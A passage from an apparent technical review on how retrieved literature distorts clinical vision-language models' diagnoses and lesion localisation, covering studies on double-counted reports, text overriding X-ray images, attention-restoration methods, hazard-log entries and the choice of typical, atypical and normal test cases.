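Setting the prior correctly means counting patients instead of papers. Suppose the four abstracts that stress the subcortical site all draw on the same group of 25 patients, 15 of whom had subcortical lesions, and the fifth describes 100 other patients, 30 of whom had subcortical lesions. In total, 45 of the 125 patients had subcortical lesions and 80 had cortical ones, so the prior odds of a cortical lesion are 80 to 45. The scan multiplies these odds by 4, which gives about 7 to 1, or a probability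 of 88%. Counted this way, the five abstracts make a cortical lesion more likely, even though they led the model to a subcortical site.

Even 45 in 125 might not match the true frequency of the site. Researchers publish some cases because they are unusual, and specialist hospitals see patients whom other hospitals could not diagnose. A better prior would come from a study that included every patient with the disease over a stated period, at hospitals similar to the one using the system.

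Sometimes the literature should outweigh the image. If more than 80% of comparable patients had subcortical lesions, the prior odds of a cortical lesion would be below 1 to 4, so a subcortical lesion would still be more likely even if the scan favoured the cortex by 4 to 1. An investigator therefore cannot call every shift toward the typical site an error. The shift is much more clearly an error when the lesion is plainly visible, because the image evidence is then far stronger than 4 to 1 and hardly any prior would justify a box on normal tissue.

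### Repeated and conflicting reports

Nobody has shown that a vision-language model multiplies likelihood ratios as the example supposes, but there is direct evidence that language models over-count related reports. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with papers from clinical trials. In one case, the model first received the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, and then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

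When Krishna and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly which paper came from an independent study, it was right in all 10 attempts, and it did equally well in two other cases of this kind. But when they asked it in separate runs to judge the combined evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent support in all 15 attempts across the three cases. It recognised exact repeats and unchanged evidence in all 45 control runs, so a filter that removes only identical text would not solve the problem.

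"Publication count is not study count," Krishna and colleagues write. For the same reason, the *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to systematic reviews, recommends linking all reports of one study. In two further cases, GPT-5.5 made the error in four runs in five, but in none when instructed to group the evidence by study. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error in every run with or without that instruction. These results cover very few clinical questions, and repeated runs on the same question show only that the error is stable.

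Newer models can weigh related reports correctly when given the correlation between their errors. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being correct, and the prompt stated the correlation between errors from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.27 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if they are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched these weights almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model run with reasoning mode off, gave three copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports.

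Abstracts rarely state how much their patient groups overlap, so a clinical system would have to estimate the overlap, which Shao and colleagues supplied in their test. The reports in their test were also about the fact in question, whereas an abstract is about other patients. A model could therefore pass this test and still treat an abstract as an observation of the patient.

To find out whether repetition caused a shift, an investigator can group the abstracts by trial number, hospital and authors, keep one from each group and rerun the case. But discarding too much can make the answers less accurate. When Shao and colleagues told the models to count each source only once, Opus and Sol became less accurate on reports whose errors were unrelated, because the instruction made them ignore real evidence.

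Repetition can influence a model even when it all comes from a single document. Naphade gave four models sets of documents that all opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases of one document reversed 70% to 77% of the answers, compared with 63% to 68% for documents with separate content. When some documents were for and others against, the models agreed with the majority on 68% to 73% of questions. This is weaker evidence that the models count documents, because the most common view among web pages is probably also the most common in the models' training data.

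Retrieved abstracts may also contradict one another. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five models standard questions about medicines and gave them five PubMed abstracts per question. They chose the abstracts that were most similar to the question, that most contradicted the other search results, or that least contradicted them. They scored each answer by the words it shared with the medicine's official patient leaflet.

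Javadi and colleagues report that the average score was 18.2% lower with the most contradictory abstracts than with those most similar to the question, but the scores in their results table imply a fall of about 12%. The least contradictory abstracts also lowered the score, by about 9%, so most of the loss seems to come from choosing abstracts by something other than similarity. The score is based on shared words, which are a poor measure of correctness because an answer can repeat most of a leaflet and get the dose wrong. The study is therefore weak evidence that contradiction itself does much damage.

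Abstracts about overlapping conditions often don't contradict one another, since each can be accurate about its own disease. In such cases, a program that removed only contradictory abstracts would keep them all.

### When the text contradicts the image

The most direct evidence that text can override an image comes from chest X-rays. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 X-rays with their accompanying text and asked whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal. Half were normal, and the rest each showed one of five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. The researchers then replaced either the text or the image with one from a patient whose correct answer was the opposite.

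The table shows the share of answers that matched the original patient's label.

| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original image and text | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Original image, opposite patient's text | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Original text, opposite patient's image | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Image only | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A model that ignored the image would produce almost the same results. If it reads the text correctly 83% of the time, text from a patient with the opposite label will lead it to the wrong answer 83% of the time, which leaves an accuracy of 0.17. GPT-5 could get some information from the X-ray, since it scored 0.67 with the image alone, but it used almost none of that information once it had text.

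The other six models, including two versions of MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, showed the same pattern. With conflicting text, accuracy ranged from 0.17 to 0.34 across all eight models. Restrepo and colleagues also report rates of harmful flips, but these are inconsistent with the accuracy figures, which are safer to use. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, so at least 78% of its correct answers became wrong, but the reported rate is 62%.

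*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, found a similar imbalance in six open models. The group swapped text and images for 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 eye scans from a test for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Swapping the text hurt performance far more than swapping the image. The group also compared the models' output probabilities with their accuracy and found many confident errors after the text swap. For some models, higher confidence accompanied lower accuracy. A hospital could not rely on a confidence threshold to catch such errors.

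#### The text claimed to describe the patient

These experiments are less relevant to literature search than they first appear, because the misleading text was presented as describing the patient the model was assessing. Doctors normally expect a patient's record to be about that patient. If the record describes fluid around the lungs and the X-ray looks clear, a doctor might suspect a filing error, but might also wonder whether the X-ray missed something.

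A rough calculation suggests that following the text was often the models' best choice. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from text alone, or odds of about 4.9 to 1, and 67% of the time from the image alone, or about 2 to 1. If the errors are independent and both inputs concern the same patient, then when the two conflict, the odds favour the text by 4.9 to 2, or about 2.4 to 1. The scoring also favoured the text, because the correct labels came from CheXpert, a method that extracts diagnoses from written reports.

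The same defence does not apply to an abstract about other patients, which can inform the prior but does not report where this patient's lesion is. The chest X-ray results therefore show that text can almost entirely override an image, but they do not show whether models give a journal abstract the same authority as a patient's record.

Restrepo and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt told the models to prioritise the image, and the results barely changed. This weakens the defence, although the models may have relied on the text because they read X-rays poorly.

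Irrelevant history had a much smaller effect on the strongest models. Restrepo and colleagues used GPT-5 to write up to five earlier reports for each patient, covering a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a previous chest X-ray. The findings in these reports were normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. With all five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. Accuracy fell much more in some smaller models, from 0.79 to 0.66 in LLaVA 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.71 in MedGemma 1.5.

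This suggests that strong models can separate text about the current examination from older or unrelated text, which is encouraging for systems that retrieve abstracts. But the input still included the correct text for the current X-ray, so a model could have ignored the old reports and followed the current one without using the image. A system that searches the literature before anyone has reported the scan has no such report to follow. This was true in the MELAS case, where the box moved away from a visible lesion.

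### How retrieved text changes attention to the image

In *The Cost of Context*, Jung and Wang (2026) looked inside the models for a mechanism behind harmful flips, which they call recorruption. They studied cases where the retrieved text included an accurate description of the image. For chest X-rays, they gave the model five reports. The third was the patient's own report, and the other four were similar reports from the same collection.

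MedGemma-4B's average score rose from 63.76% without the retrieved reports to 66.33% with them. The score measures how well the findings in the model's answer match those in the reference report. With retrieval, the model lost an average of 13.56 points on cases where it had earned some credit without it, and gained an average of 28.00 points on cases with room for improvement. The average score of CheXagent-8B, another medical model, fell slightly with the reports, from 65.51% to 64.56%.

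These are poor results for models that were given the patient's own report. However, the other four reports may have caused many of the losses, so the experiment does not show that an accurate document is harmful by itself. A test with only the patient's report would separate the two effects.

A second experiment, by Jung and Wang, is closer to literature search. They showed models pictures of people at work, added a general encyclopedia passage about the profession that didn't mention gender, and checked whether the model's pronouns matched the person in the picture. With the passage added, a model from the Qwen2.5-VL family got 5.41% of the cases it had first answered correctly wrong, and 26.62% of the rest right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell only from 84.91% to 84.34%. Adding accurate text about a category can therefore be followed by new errors about an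 individual, even when the text doesn't support the wrong answer.

#### Measuring attention mass and sharpness

The models in this study split images into small patches and text into pieces of words, and process both as tokens. Before producing a word, the model assigns each token an attention weight, which controls how much that token contributes to the result. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on the text leaves less for the image.

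Jung and Wang examined the weights just before the model produced the first word of its answer. They defined visual attention mass, *M*, as the total weight on the image tokens:

*M* = Σ *A*ᵢ

Here *A*ᵢ is the weight on image token *i*, and the sum covers only image tokens. They defined visual attention sharpness, *S*, as

*S* = 1 − (−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *n*

where *p*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ / *M* and *n* is the number of image tokens. The expression in brackets is the entropy of the attention within the image, a measure of how widely it spreads. Sharpness is 0 when every patch receives equal weight and 1 when a single patch receives all of it.

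In an invented example, an image has four patches. Without retrieved text, the patches receive weights of 0.35, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the question receives the remaining 0.50. The mass is 0.50 and the sharpness is 0.32. After retrieval, the patch weights are 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so the mass falls to 0.20 and the sharpness to 0.04. The model now gives the image less weight and no longer concentrates that weight on one patch.

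Both measures fell when Jung and Wang added documents. Some loss of mass is inevitable, because more tokens share the same total. The loss of sharpness is more informative, because if the new text reduced the weight on every patch by the same proportion, the values of *p*ᵢ and the sharpness would not change.

#### Bias toward the end of the text

Jung and Wang also compared the models' answers with different parts of the retrieved text and found that the wording overlapped most with the end. Accuracy was highest when the decisive information appeared only in the last fifth. They conclude that some answers were correct by coincidence, because the model copied from the end of the text and the right answer happened to be there.

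Naphade found the opposite bias in text-only models, which gave the first documents more influence than the last. The direction of the bias may depend on the model, the task or the layout of the prompt. An investigator can test for the bias by shuffling the abstracts. If the lesion box moves when only their order changes, the model is not locating the lesion from the image alone.

#### Why successes show the same profile

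Jung and Wang found no statistical difference in attention mass or sharpness between the cases that succeeded with retrieval and those that failed. This is a problem for their explanation, because if attention to the image drops equally in both groups, the drop alone cannot determine which answers become wrong.

It could still be part of the cause. Suppose retrieval always weakens the model's use of the image, so the answer depends mainly on whichever text the model follows. The answer will then be right when that text agrees with the image and wrong when it does not, and the attention profile will be the same for right and wrong answers. The higher accuracy when the decisive information came last fits this account.

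The same observations fit a simpler explanation, that longer inputs always change attention and the change is harmless. An attention weight measures how much a token contributes at one point in the calculation, but not what information the model uses from it. The only way to tell which explanation is right is to change the attention and see whether the answers change.

#### Restoring attention

Jung and Wang did this with a correction named BAIR. The model first processes the image and question without the retrieved text, and the program records the mass and sharpness. When the model then processes the full input, the program adjusts the weights toward those two values. It does this once, before the first word of the answer, without retraining the model.

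To restore sharpness, the program rescales the differences between image patches until the formula gives the recorded value. It then multiplies the image weights by a common factor to restore the mass. If the image's total weight is *V*, the text's is *T* and the target mass is *M*, the factor *k* must satisfy *kV* / (*kV* + *T*) = *M*, which gives

*k* = *MT* / (*V*(1 − *M*)).

In the four-patch example, *V* is 0.20, *T* is 0.80 and the target is 0.50, so *k* is 4. A setting controls how far the program moves toward the target, and moving about halfway worked best for MedGemma. BAIR also reduces the weight on the beginning or end of the text if that part receives more than average.

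The table shows MedGemma's chest X-ray results. The gain and loss columns use the same averages as before and compare against the model's answers without retrieval.

| Method | Overall score | Average gain | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 63.76 | – | – |
| Retrieval | 66.33 | 28.00 | 13.56 |
| Retrieval, with an instruction to trust the image | 65.38 | 26.68 | 14.13 |
| Retrieval, with MS-PoE | 67.17 | 20.68 | 7.85 |
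| Retrieval, with BAIR | 68.31 | 24.25 | 8.40 |

BAIR reduced the average loss by 38% and the average gain by only 13%. If it had just weakened the influence of all retrieved text, both would probably have fallen by a similar proportion. The overall improvement of two points is also larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was about 0.7 points. CheXagent improved from 64.56% to 66.17%, slightly above its score without retrieval.

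These results support the idea that attention affects the answer, but they do not show that reduced attention to the image was the main cause. Both this and the bias toward the ends of the text probably contributed. MS-PoE, an existing method that changes how a model represents the position of words, reduced the loss to 7.85 without directly restoring attention to the image. However, when Jung and Wang tested the two parts of BAIR separately, restoring attention to the image prevented more losses than reducing the bias toward the ends of the text.

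BAIR increased the running time by about 10% on chest X-rays, and developers may need a small set of test cases to choose its setting for a new task. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, so hospitals could not add it to a closed model themselves. Jung and Wang applied it to written answers, so nobody yet knows whether it would correct a misplaced lesion box on a scan.

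## Listing the errors to test for and the harm they can do

A hazard log records each way a system could harm patients, along with the causes, the controls and the risk that remains. Some regulators require developers to keep one. For a system that searches the literature, the safety team starts by listing the wrong answers the system could give, then works out how each might affect a patient. The team can test an entry such as "names multiple sclerosis when the patient has lymphoma" because it specifies which cases to collect and which answers to count as failures. An entry such as "inaccurate diagnosis" is too vague to test.

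The list should include errors that models also make without retrieval, since a wrong answer harms the patient equally whether it came from a retrieved abstract or from training. The team also needs to know how often each error occurs with retrieval switched off, because if the rate is the same, removing retrieval will not reduce it.

### Errors in diagnosis

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| A common disease replaces a rare one | Tumour-like demyelination becomes ordinary multiple sclerosis |
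| A rare disease replaces a common one | An ordinary stroke becomes an unusual syndrome that fills the case reports |
| Retrieved text overrides a correct answer | The model has the right disease before the search and a wrong one afterwards |
| An atypical case becomes a typical one | The system reports several lesions, as the abstracts do, when the scan shows one |
| A qualifier disappears | The system applies a finding about adults to a child, or a late-stage sign to early disease |
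| A dangerous alternative drops off the list | Lymphoma is the third of five suggestions before the search and missing afterwards |

Retrieval can also keep a model from diagnosing a common disease when the patient has a rare one. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions from published case reports in which the usual guidelines had not been enough. Each asked for the next step, such as a diagnosis, test or treatment. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and up to 82% with retrieved case reports. The conditions favoured retrieval, because the collection held only case reports and included the one behind each question. A PubMed search might return mostly reviews of the usual presentation, and there might be no published case similar to the patient's.

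For the same reason, a system can also make the opposite error and diagnose a rare disease when the patient has a common one. Fagundes and colleagues warn that the collection behind LouiS may over-represent rare or atypical strokes, because researchers are more likely to publish them. A team that tests only rare diseases would miss this error.

Models do worse on atypical cases even without retrieved literature. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 medical images of unusual anatomy and 100 matched images of ordinary anatomy, using simple questions about what was visible. Average accuracy was 71% on the ordinary images and 28% on the unusual ones. Depending on the model, between 41% and 95% of the wrong answers on unusual images would have been right for ordinary anatomy. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two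 separate kidneys 96% of the time.

The images were readable, since three medical students averaged 83% on the unusual ones. When Mayer and colleagues warned models that the anatomy might be rare, accuracy rose by 4 to 14 points in all but one model, where it fell. When given "unsure" as an option, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the unusual images.

A system can leave out a qualifier even when it has found the right document. When Lee and colleagues gave models the exact case report that contained the answer, the models still made errors, some by leaving out a required condition or component. In an example from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug. The study did not address which dose was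 safe.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues also found that retrieval can make a model leave out essential facts that the search failed to find. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, included 46.7% of these facts when it answered from memory, but only 39.4% when it had the retrieved passages. A warning or an alternative diagnosis could be lost in the same way, and a test that scores only the main diagnosis would not detect the omission.

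### A correct classifier overridden

Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs*, tested a system in which the language model usually received the right answer along with the retrieved text. They took blood counts from five patients for each of 103 diseases and used equations to simulate how the counts might change over time. A neural network classifier learned to name the disease from these simulated changes. A program also described each change in words and used the description to search 19 disease patterns drawn from clinical guidance. GPT-4o-mini received the classifier's top three diseases and the three closest patterns, and wrote a diagnosis with alternatives, evidence and caveats.

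In the 96 cases with usable output, the classifier was right 88 times (91.7%), but the written answer included the true disease only 69 times (71.9%). At least 19 of the classifier's 88 correct diagnoses (22%) were therefore missing from the written answer, even as alternatives. Feto and colleagues call this "retrieval-over-classifier override" and describe it as the system's main failure.

They also used GPT-4o to score each answer from 1 to 5. Grounding averaged 3.60 when the classifier was right and 3.63 when it was wrong, while the score for the diagnosis itself fell from 4.15 to 3.13. Feto and colleagues conclude that developers must monitor grounding and correctness separately. The conclusion is reasonable, but this comparison supports it only weakly. The classifier was wrong in only eight cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in grounding runs from −0.46 to 0.42.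 The comparison also groups cases by whether the classifier was right, not by whether the final answer was. Cases where a correct classifier was overridden and the final answer was wrong are therefore grouped with the successes, so the scores don't show how well grounded those wrong answers were.

The 22% rate is not a realistic estimate for a hospital system. With 19 patterns for 103 diseases, at least 84 diseases had no pattern of their own. The prompt restricted the model to citing retrieved patterns, so for those diseases it had no pattern to cite in support of the right answer. A PubMed search can also miss a rare disease, but it would rarely leave so many diseases uncovered.

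The data were also simulated, and Feto and colleagues acknowledge that the counts do not always rise and fall as they would in a real patient. The classifier could learn the simulated pattern anyway, but the language model read a description of it that might fit a different disease, so departing from the classifier may have been a sensible response to misleading information. Feto and colleagues did not run the language model without the 19 patterns, so the study does not show how many correct answers were lost because of retrieval.

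The grounding scores came from an AI judge that no clinician checked, but the counts of 88 and 69 don't depend on that judge. They are good evidence that a system can receive the right diagnosis and leave it out of a well-referenced answer. A hospital can look for this error directly if the system saves its diagnosis from before the search as well as its final one.

### Patient cases and factual questions

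The choice of test questions affects how many of these errors a team will find. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) wrote 130 questions from 13 American neurology guidelines, half asking for facts and half describing invented patients. They asked each system every question four times, and neurologists marked the answers.

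When GPT-4o could search the guidelines, its share of correct answers rose from 60% to 87% and its share of wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%. The remaining answers had smaller inaccuracies. This is a large benefit, but the collection it searched contained exactly the guidelines that the questions came from. With the search, GPT-4o answered 92% of the factual questions and 82% of the patient cases correctly. A Llama model that searched the web scored 72% on the factual questions and 63% on the patient cases.

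Masanneck and colleagues suggest that a patient description shares fewer words with a guideline than a factual question does, so the search finds passages that are less relevant. Most of the models without retrieval showed smaller differences between the two kinds of question, which supports this explanation.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Masanneck and colleagues report that it was statistically significant for GPT-4o with the guidelines, but not for the web-searching model after correction for multiple tests. The four answers to each question tended to agree, and GPT-4o's ratings with the guidelines varied on only 15 of the 130 questions. The 260 answers to each kind of question are therefore closer to 65 independent observations than to 260. This puts the margin of error on GPT-4o's 10-point gap at about 11 points, though it could be narrower because the questions came in pairs on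 the same subject. Even so, a safety team should not use accuracy on factual questions to estimate the likelihood of a diagnostic error.

Some errors in the study also came from the text itself. Systems combined an older recommendation with the current one, or found the right guideline but did not mention that the treatment was off-label (not approved by regulators for that use). The log should therefore list "outdated source" as a possible cause, alongside the shift toward common patterns.

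### Errors in location

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong structure | The system marks the tissue beside the ventricles instead of the corpus callosum |
| Wrong side | The lesion is on the patient's left and the answer names the right |
| Wrong vascular territory | The answer names an artery that does not supply the damaged area |
| Wrong extent | The box covers half of the lesion, or one lesion out of two |
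| Box moved to the textbook site | The box covers the lesion before the search and the disease's usual site afterwards |
| Right diagnosis, wrong site | The system names MELAS and marks tissue outside the lesion |
| Wrong diagnosis, right site | The system marks the MELAS lesion and calls it glioblastoma |
| Wrong scan | The answer describes a lesion from last year's scan as if it were current |

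One answer can belong in several rows. For example, a box that has moved to the textbook site also marks the wrong structure. Diagnosis and site together need their own rows because one can improve while the other gets worse. In the MELAS case of Alim and colleagues, the search corrected the diagnosis but misplaced the box.

Even without retrieval, a model can locate a lesion correctly but give the wrong diagnosis. The review *Large language models for neurology* (Wunsch and Hier, 2026) describes a test of the medical model OpenBioLLM on 25 textbook cases. The model often located the lesion correctly, but it gave the right diagnosis in only 38% of cases.

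Models can confuse left and right because radiologists view scans as if facing the patient, so the patient's right appears on the left of the image. *Your other Left!* (2025) tested whether models could answer questions about left and right on medical images. GPT-4o and Pixtral did no better than chance on images in the standard view. They did better when the researchers flipped or rotated the images so that left in the image matched the patient's left. They also reached high accuracy when the researchers removed the names of organs from the questions, which suggests that the models could detect the positions but relied on knowledge of anatomy to answer. A system might therefore draw its box on the correct side but name the wrong side in the text, so testers should score both.

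Models also struggle to name the structure where a lesion lies. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on questions about repeated brain MRI scans of the same patients. GPT-5 scored 88.8% on questions about how a scan was acquired but 40.5% on questions about lesion location, where the best model reached only 48.2%. In free-text answers, models often assigned a finding to the wrong date, reversed the direction of a change or added anatomy that the record did not support. None of these models searched the literature, so a team whose system names the wrong structure in half its test cases may have found a weakness in image reading unrelated to retrieval.

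### Locating a stroke from the patient's signs

In the brainstem study, where GPT-4 favoured the pons, Beste and colleagues tested six OpenAI models and three neurologists on naming both the region and the side of each stroke. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 56%, and the neurologists scored between 32% and 37%. But 41 of the 109 strokes were in the right side of the pons, so always giving that answer would have scored 38%, more than any of the neurologists.

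The ranking changes if the midbrain, pons and medulla count equally. GPT-5 comes first with an average of 41%, followed by GPT-4o with 40%. GPT-4 falls to 33%, behind two of the three neurologists. These averages are imprecise because the midbrain and medulla groups had only 16 patients each. The neurologists also worked from written lists of symptoms and might have done better if they had examined the patients. For the hazard log, "places a medullary stroke in the pons" is a more useful entry than "low accuracy on brainstem strokes".

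The best evidence that retrieval can help with this task comes from the trial of LouiS. In the paired part of the trial, 62 medical students and doctors answered written cases alone and then with LouiS. The average share of correct answers rose from 68.4% to 76.3%, a gain of 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 11.8). Twenty-one people improved, three got worse and the rest stayed the same. Thirty answers changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong.

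Most participants answered five cases in each condition, which gives about 310 pairs of answers. About 212 of the initial answers were right, and five of these (roughly 2%) changed to wrong after participants used LouiS. Of the answers that began wrong, roughly 31% changed to right. Because there were only five harmful changes, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 5%.

Participants could reject LouiS's answers, so the five changes do not show how often it gives bad suggestions. An automated system would have no human review to filter them out. Everyone answered first without LouiS, so some of the gain may have come from people correcting themselves on a second look. Three neurologists from the project wrote the answer key, and the trial did not measure clinical outcomes.

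Fagundes and colleagues found that wrong answers clustered on pairs of similar syndromes. These pairs are good candidates for the error list because each corresponds to a specific mistake, confusing one syndrome with the other.

| Pair that participants confused | Difference between them | Error type |
|---|---|---|
| Benedikt and Claude syndromes | Neighbouring parts of the midbrain | Wrong structure |
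| Strokes of Heubner's artery and the anterior cerebral artery | A branch and the artery it comes from | Wrong territory or extent |
| Stroke of the lateral superior cerebellar artery, and one that overlaps with its neighbour's territory | One artery's territory or parts of two | Wrong territory |
| Wallenberg and hemimedullary syndromes | The outer part of one side of the medulla, or the whole side | Wrong extent |
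| Alexia without agraphia and visual agnosia | Inability to read, or to recognise objects by sight | Wrong syndrome from overlapping signs |

The trial does not show that retrieval caused these confusions. Fagundes and colleagues counted 181 wrong answers and attributed them to participants who had access to LouiS, but about 310 answers at 76.3% accuracy should include only about 73 wrong ones. The total may include answers given without LouiS, or some answers more than once. Neurologists also find these pairs difficult, so the team would need to compare error rates on each pair with and without the search.

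### From an error to patient harm

None of these studies followed patients to see what happened after an error. A safety team therefore has to work out how a wrong answer could lead to an injury, and who could intervene to prevent it.

Suppose the lesion in the corpus callosum is a lymphoma, but the system labels it multiple sclerosis and moves the box toward the ventricles. If the neurologist accepts the diagnosis, the patient may receive steroids, a common treatment for a relapse of multiple sclerosis. Steroids can temporarily shrink a lymphoma, so the patient may seem to improve, and a later biopsy may be inconclusive. If a surgeon used the misplaced box to plan a biopsy, the needle could take normal tissue, and the patient would need another operation. That is unlikely with a visible three-centimetre mass, since surgeons plan from the scan itself. It is more likely when the abnormality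 is faint, or when software passes the coordinates directly to the planning system.

Fagundes and colleagues note that the site of a stroke directly influences the choice of treatment and the interpretation of scans. If the system places a brainstem stroke in one of the cerebral hemispheres, a doctor who trusts the answer may concentrate on the arteries that supply most of that hemisphere. The doctor may then take longer to notice a blockage in the basilar artery, which supplies much of the brainstem, and brain tissue dies during the delay. Naming the wrong side can matter later, because surgeons sometimes clear a narrowed neck artery to prevent another stroke, and the side of the first stroke helps them decide whether that artery caused it. Brain imaging usually reveals such mistakes, so the risk is greatest when the scan is late or when an early scan misses a small stroke.

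A search that follows the model's first guess can miss a disease that needs urgent treatment. Kim, Sohn and colleagues describe a child with ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. The model's initial reasoning favoured parvovirus B19, a common virus that usually clears without treatment, so the search followed that guess and found no evidence for ehrlichiosis. Ehrlichiosis responds to antibiotics but can be fatal if treatment is late. A doctor who relied on this search might send the child home, and reading the references would not reveal the mistake because they would all be about parvovirus.

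Better average accuracy does not guarantee fewer misses of this kind. Dermatologists in the same research project reviewed the system's suggestions for 40 patients. With an improved form of retrieval, 85% of cases had an appropriate diagnosis among the first three suggestions, compared with 72.5% without retrieval. But the system missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases with retrieval and in six without. These may not be the same six cases, so a team should compare the results patient by patient.

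### A worked hazard log entry

The entry below is for a hypothetical hospital that plans to use a system like GAZE on brain MRI scans. Organisations use different severity scales, so the entry defines the severity term it uses.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | After a literature search, the system marks normal tissue at the disease's usual site instead of the visible lesion |
| Cause | Most of the retrieved abstracts describe lesions at another site, or the program has removed the scan from the model's input before the model draws the box |
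| Effect | A surgeon takes a sample of normal tissue. The patient needs a second biopsy, and treatment of a tumour starts late |
| Severity | Major, meaning an avoidable operation or lasting injury |
| Likelihood | Provisionally one patient a year, based on assumed rates that the hospital has not yet measured |
| Controls | The system saves a box before it searches. The program attaches the scan again before the final answer. A radiologist compares both boxes with the full scan. The surgical planning software does not import either box |
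| Evidence | In GAZE, search reduced one model's localisation score by almost half, but not another's. In one patient, the IoU fell from 0.68 to 0.05. The hospital has no results of its own yet |
| Remaining risk | Not acceptable until the hospital has tested the controls |

The likelihood should refer to the harm, not to the error, because most misplaced boxes will not lead to an operation. Suppose the hospital sees 100 patients a year with a lesion that fits several diseases. The team assumes that the box moves off the lesion in 10% of them, that the radiologist fails to notice in 20% of those cases, and that half of the unnoticed errors lead to a misdirected biopsy. The expected number of injured patients is then

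100 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 1 a year.

If radiologists miss 80% of the misplaced boxes instead of 20%, the estimate rises to four patients a year. The team can measure how often the box moves by running test cases, and how often radiologists notice by observing them at work. The share of unnoticed errors that lead to a misdirected biopsy is harder to measure before release, so the team should start with a cautious value. If it assumes that every unnoticed error does, the original estimate doubles to two patients a year.

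Keeping the boxes out of the planning software helps even if no one notices the error. It would not protect the patient whose lymphoma the system called multiple sclerosis, because that harm comes from the diagnosis. That harm needs a separate entry with its own controls.

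## Choosing test cases and comparison runs

To test for the errors in its hazard log, a safety team needs patients in whom those errors could occur. It also needs to run the system on the same patients several times, with different retrieved text each time, because the team can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the text caused it.

### Typical and atypical cases

A shift toward common patterns helps with typical patients, and in an average this gain can cancel out the harm to atypical ones. Suppose 100 patients have the same disease, 80 with a lesion at the usual site and 20 with a lesion elsewhere. Without retrieval, the system locates 70 of the typical lesions and 14 of the atypical ones. With retrieval, it locates 78 and 6. Overall accuracy is 84% both times, but with retrieval the system misses 14 of the 20 atypical lesions instead of 6. If the team had tested only typical patients,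 accuracy would have risen from 88% to 98%.

The team therefore needs typical and atypical patients for every disease in a group of overlapping conditions, and should report the two sets of results separately. For a mass in the corpus callosum, the group might look like this.

| Disease | Typical case | Atypical case |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | Several small lesions beside the ventricles | One large mass in the corpus callosum |
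| Lymphoma | A mass that takes up contrast evenly | A mass that takes up contrast only along its edge |
| Glioblastoma | One mass with a ring of contrast around dead tissue | Several separate masses |

An atypical case of one disease often resembles a typical case of another. For example, a lymphoma with a ring of contrast looks like a glioblastoma, so a search based on its appearance may return mostly abstracts about the wrong tumour.

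Each disease in the group should be the right answer for a fair share of the patients. Otherwise a system could score well by always naming the most common one. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, used 45 patients with glioblastoma and 45 with brain metastases. Brain metastases are tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body, and they can look very similar to glioblastoma on a scan. With equal numbers of each, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

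To find more groups, the team can run the system's searches on past cases and record which diseases appear together in the results.

### Normal scans and rare diseases

Normal scans test whether retrieved text can make the system report a lesion that isn't there. The correct output is no bounding box, and *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink* includes healthy scans with an empty reference for this purpose.

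A related test removes the lesion from an abnormal case. Khoramfar and colleagues took out every slice that showed tumour or the swelling around it, then asked four models for a diagnosis and let them answer "unsure". On contrast-enhanced scans, the models still named a tumour in 27% (GPT-5.4) to 76% (MedGemma-27B) of cases. A neuroradiologist reviewed 30 of the reduced scans without knowing the diagnosis and chose "unsure" every time. The models had read no literature, so these rates are a baseline. If adding abstracts to the same test produces more diagnoses, or boxes at the disease's usual site, those extra answers come from the text.

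A test on rare diseases should also include common ones. If a system draws poor boxes on rare diseases, it may have trouble with those diseases or with drawing boxes in general. *Dynamic Decision Learning* (2026) separates these two possibilities by testing on NOVA and on 293 scans of three common types of brain tumour.

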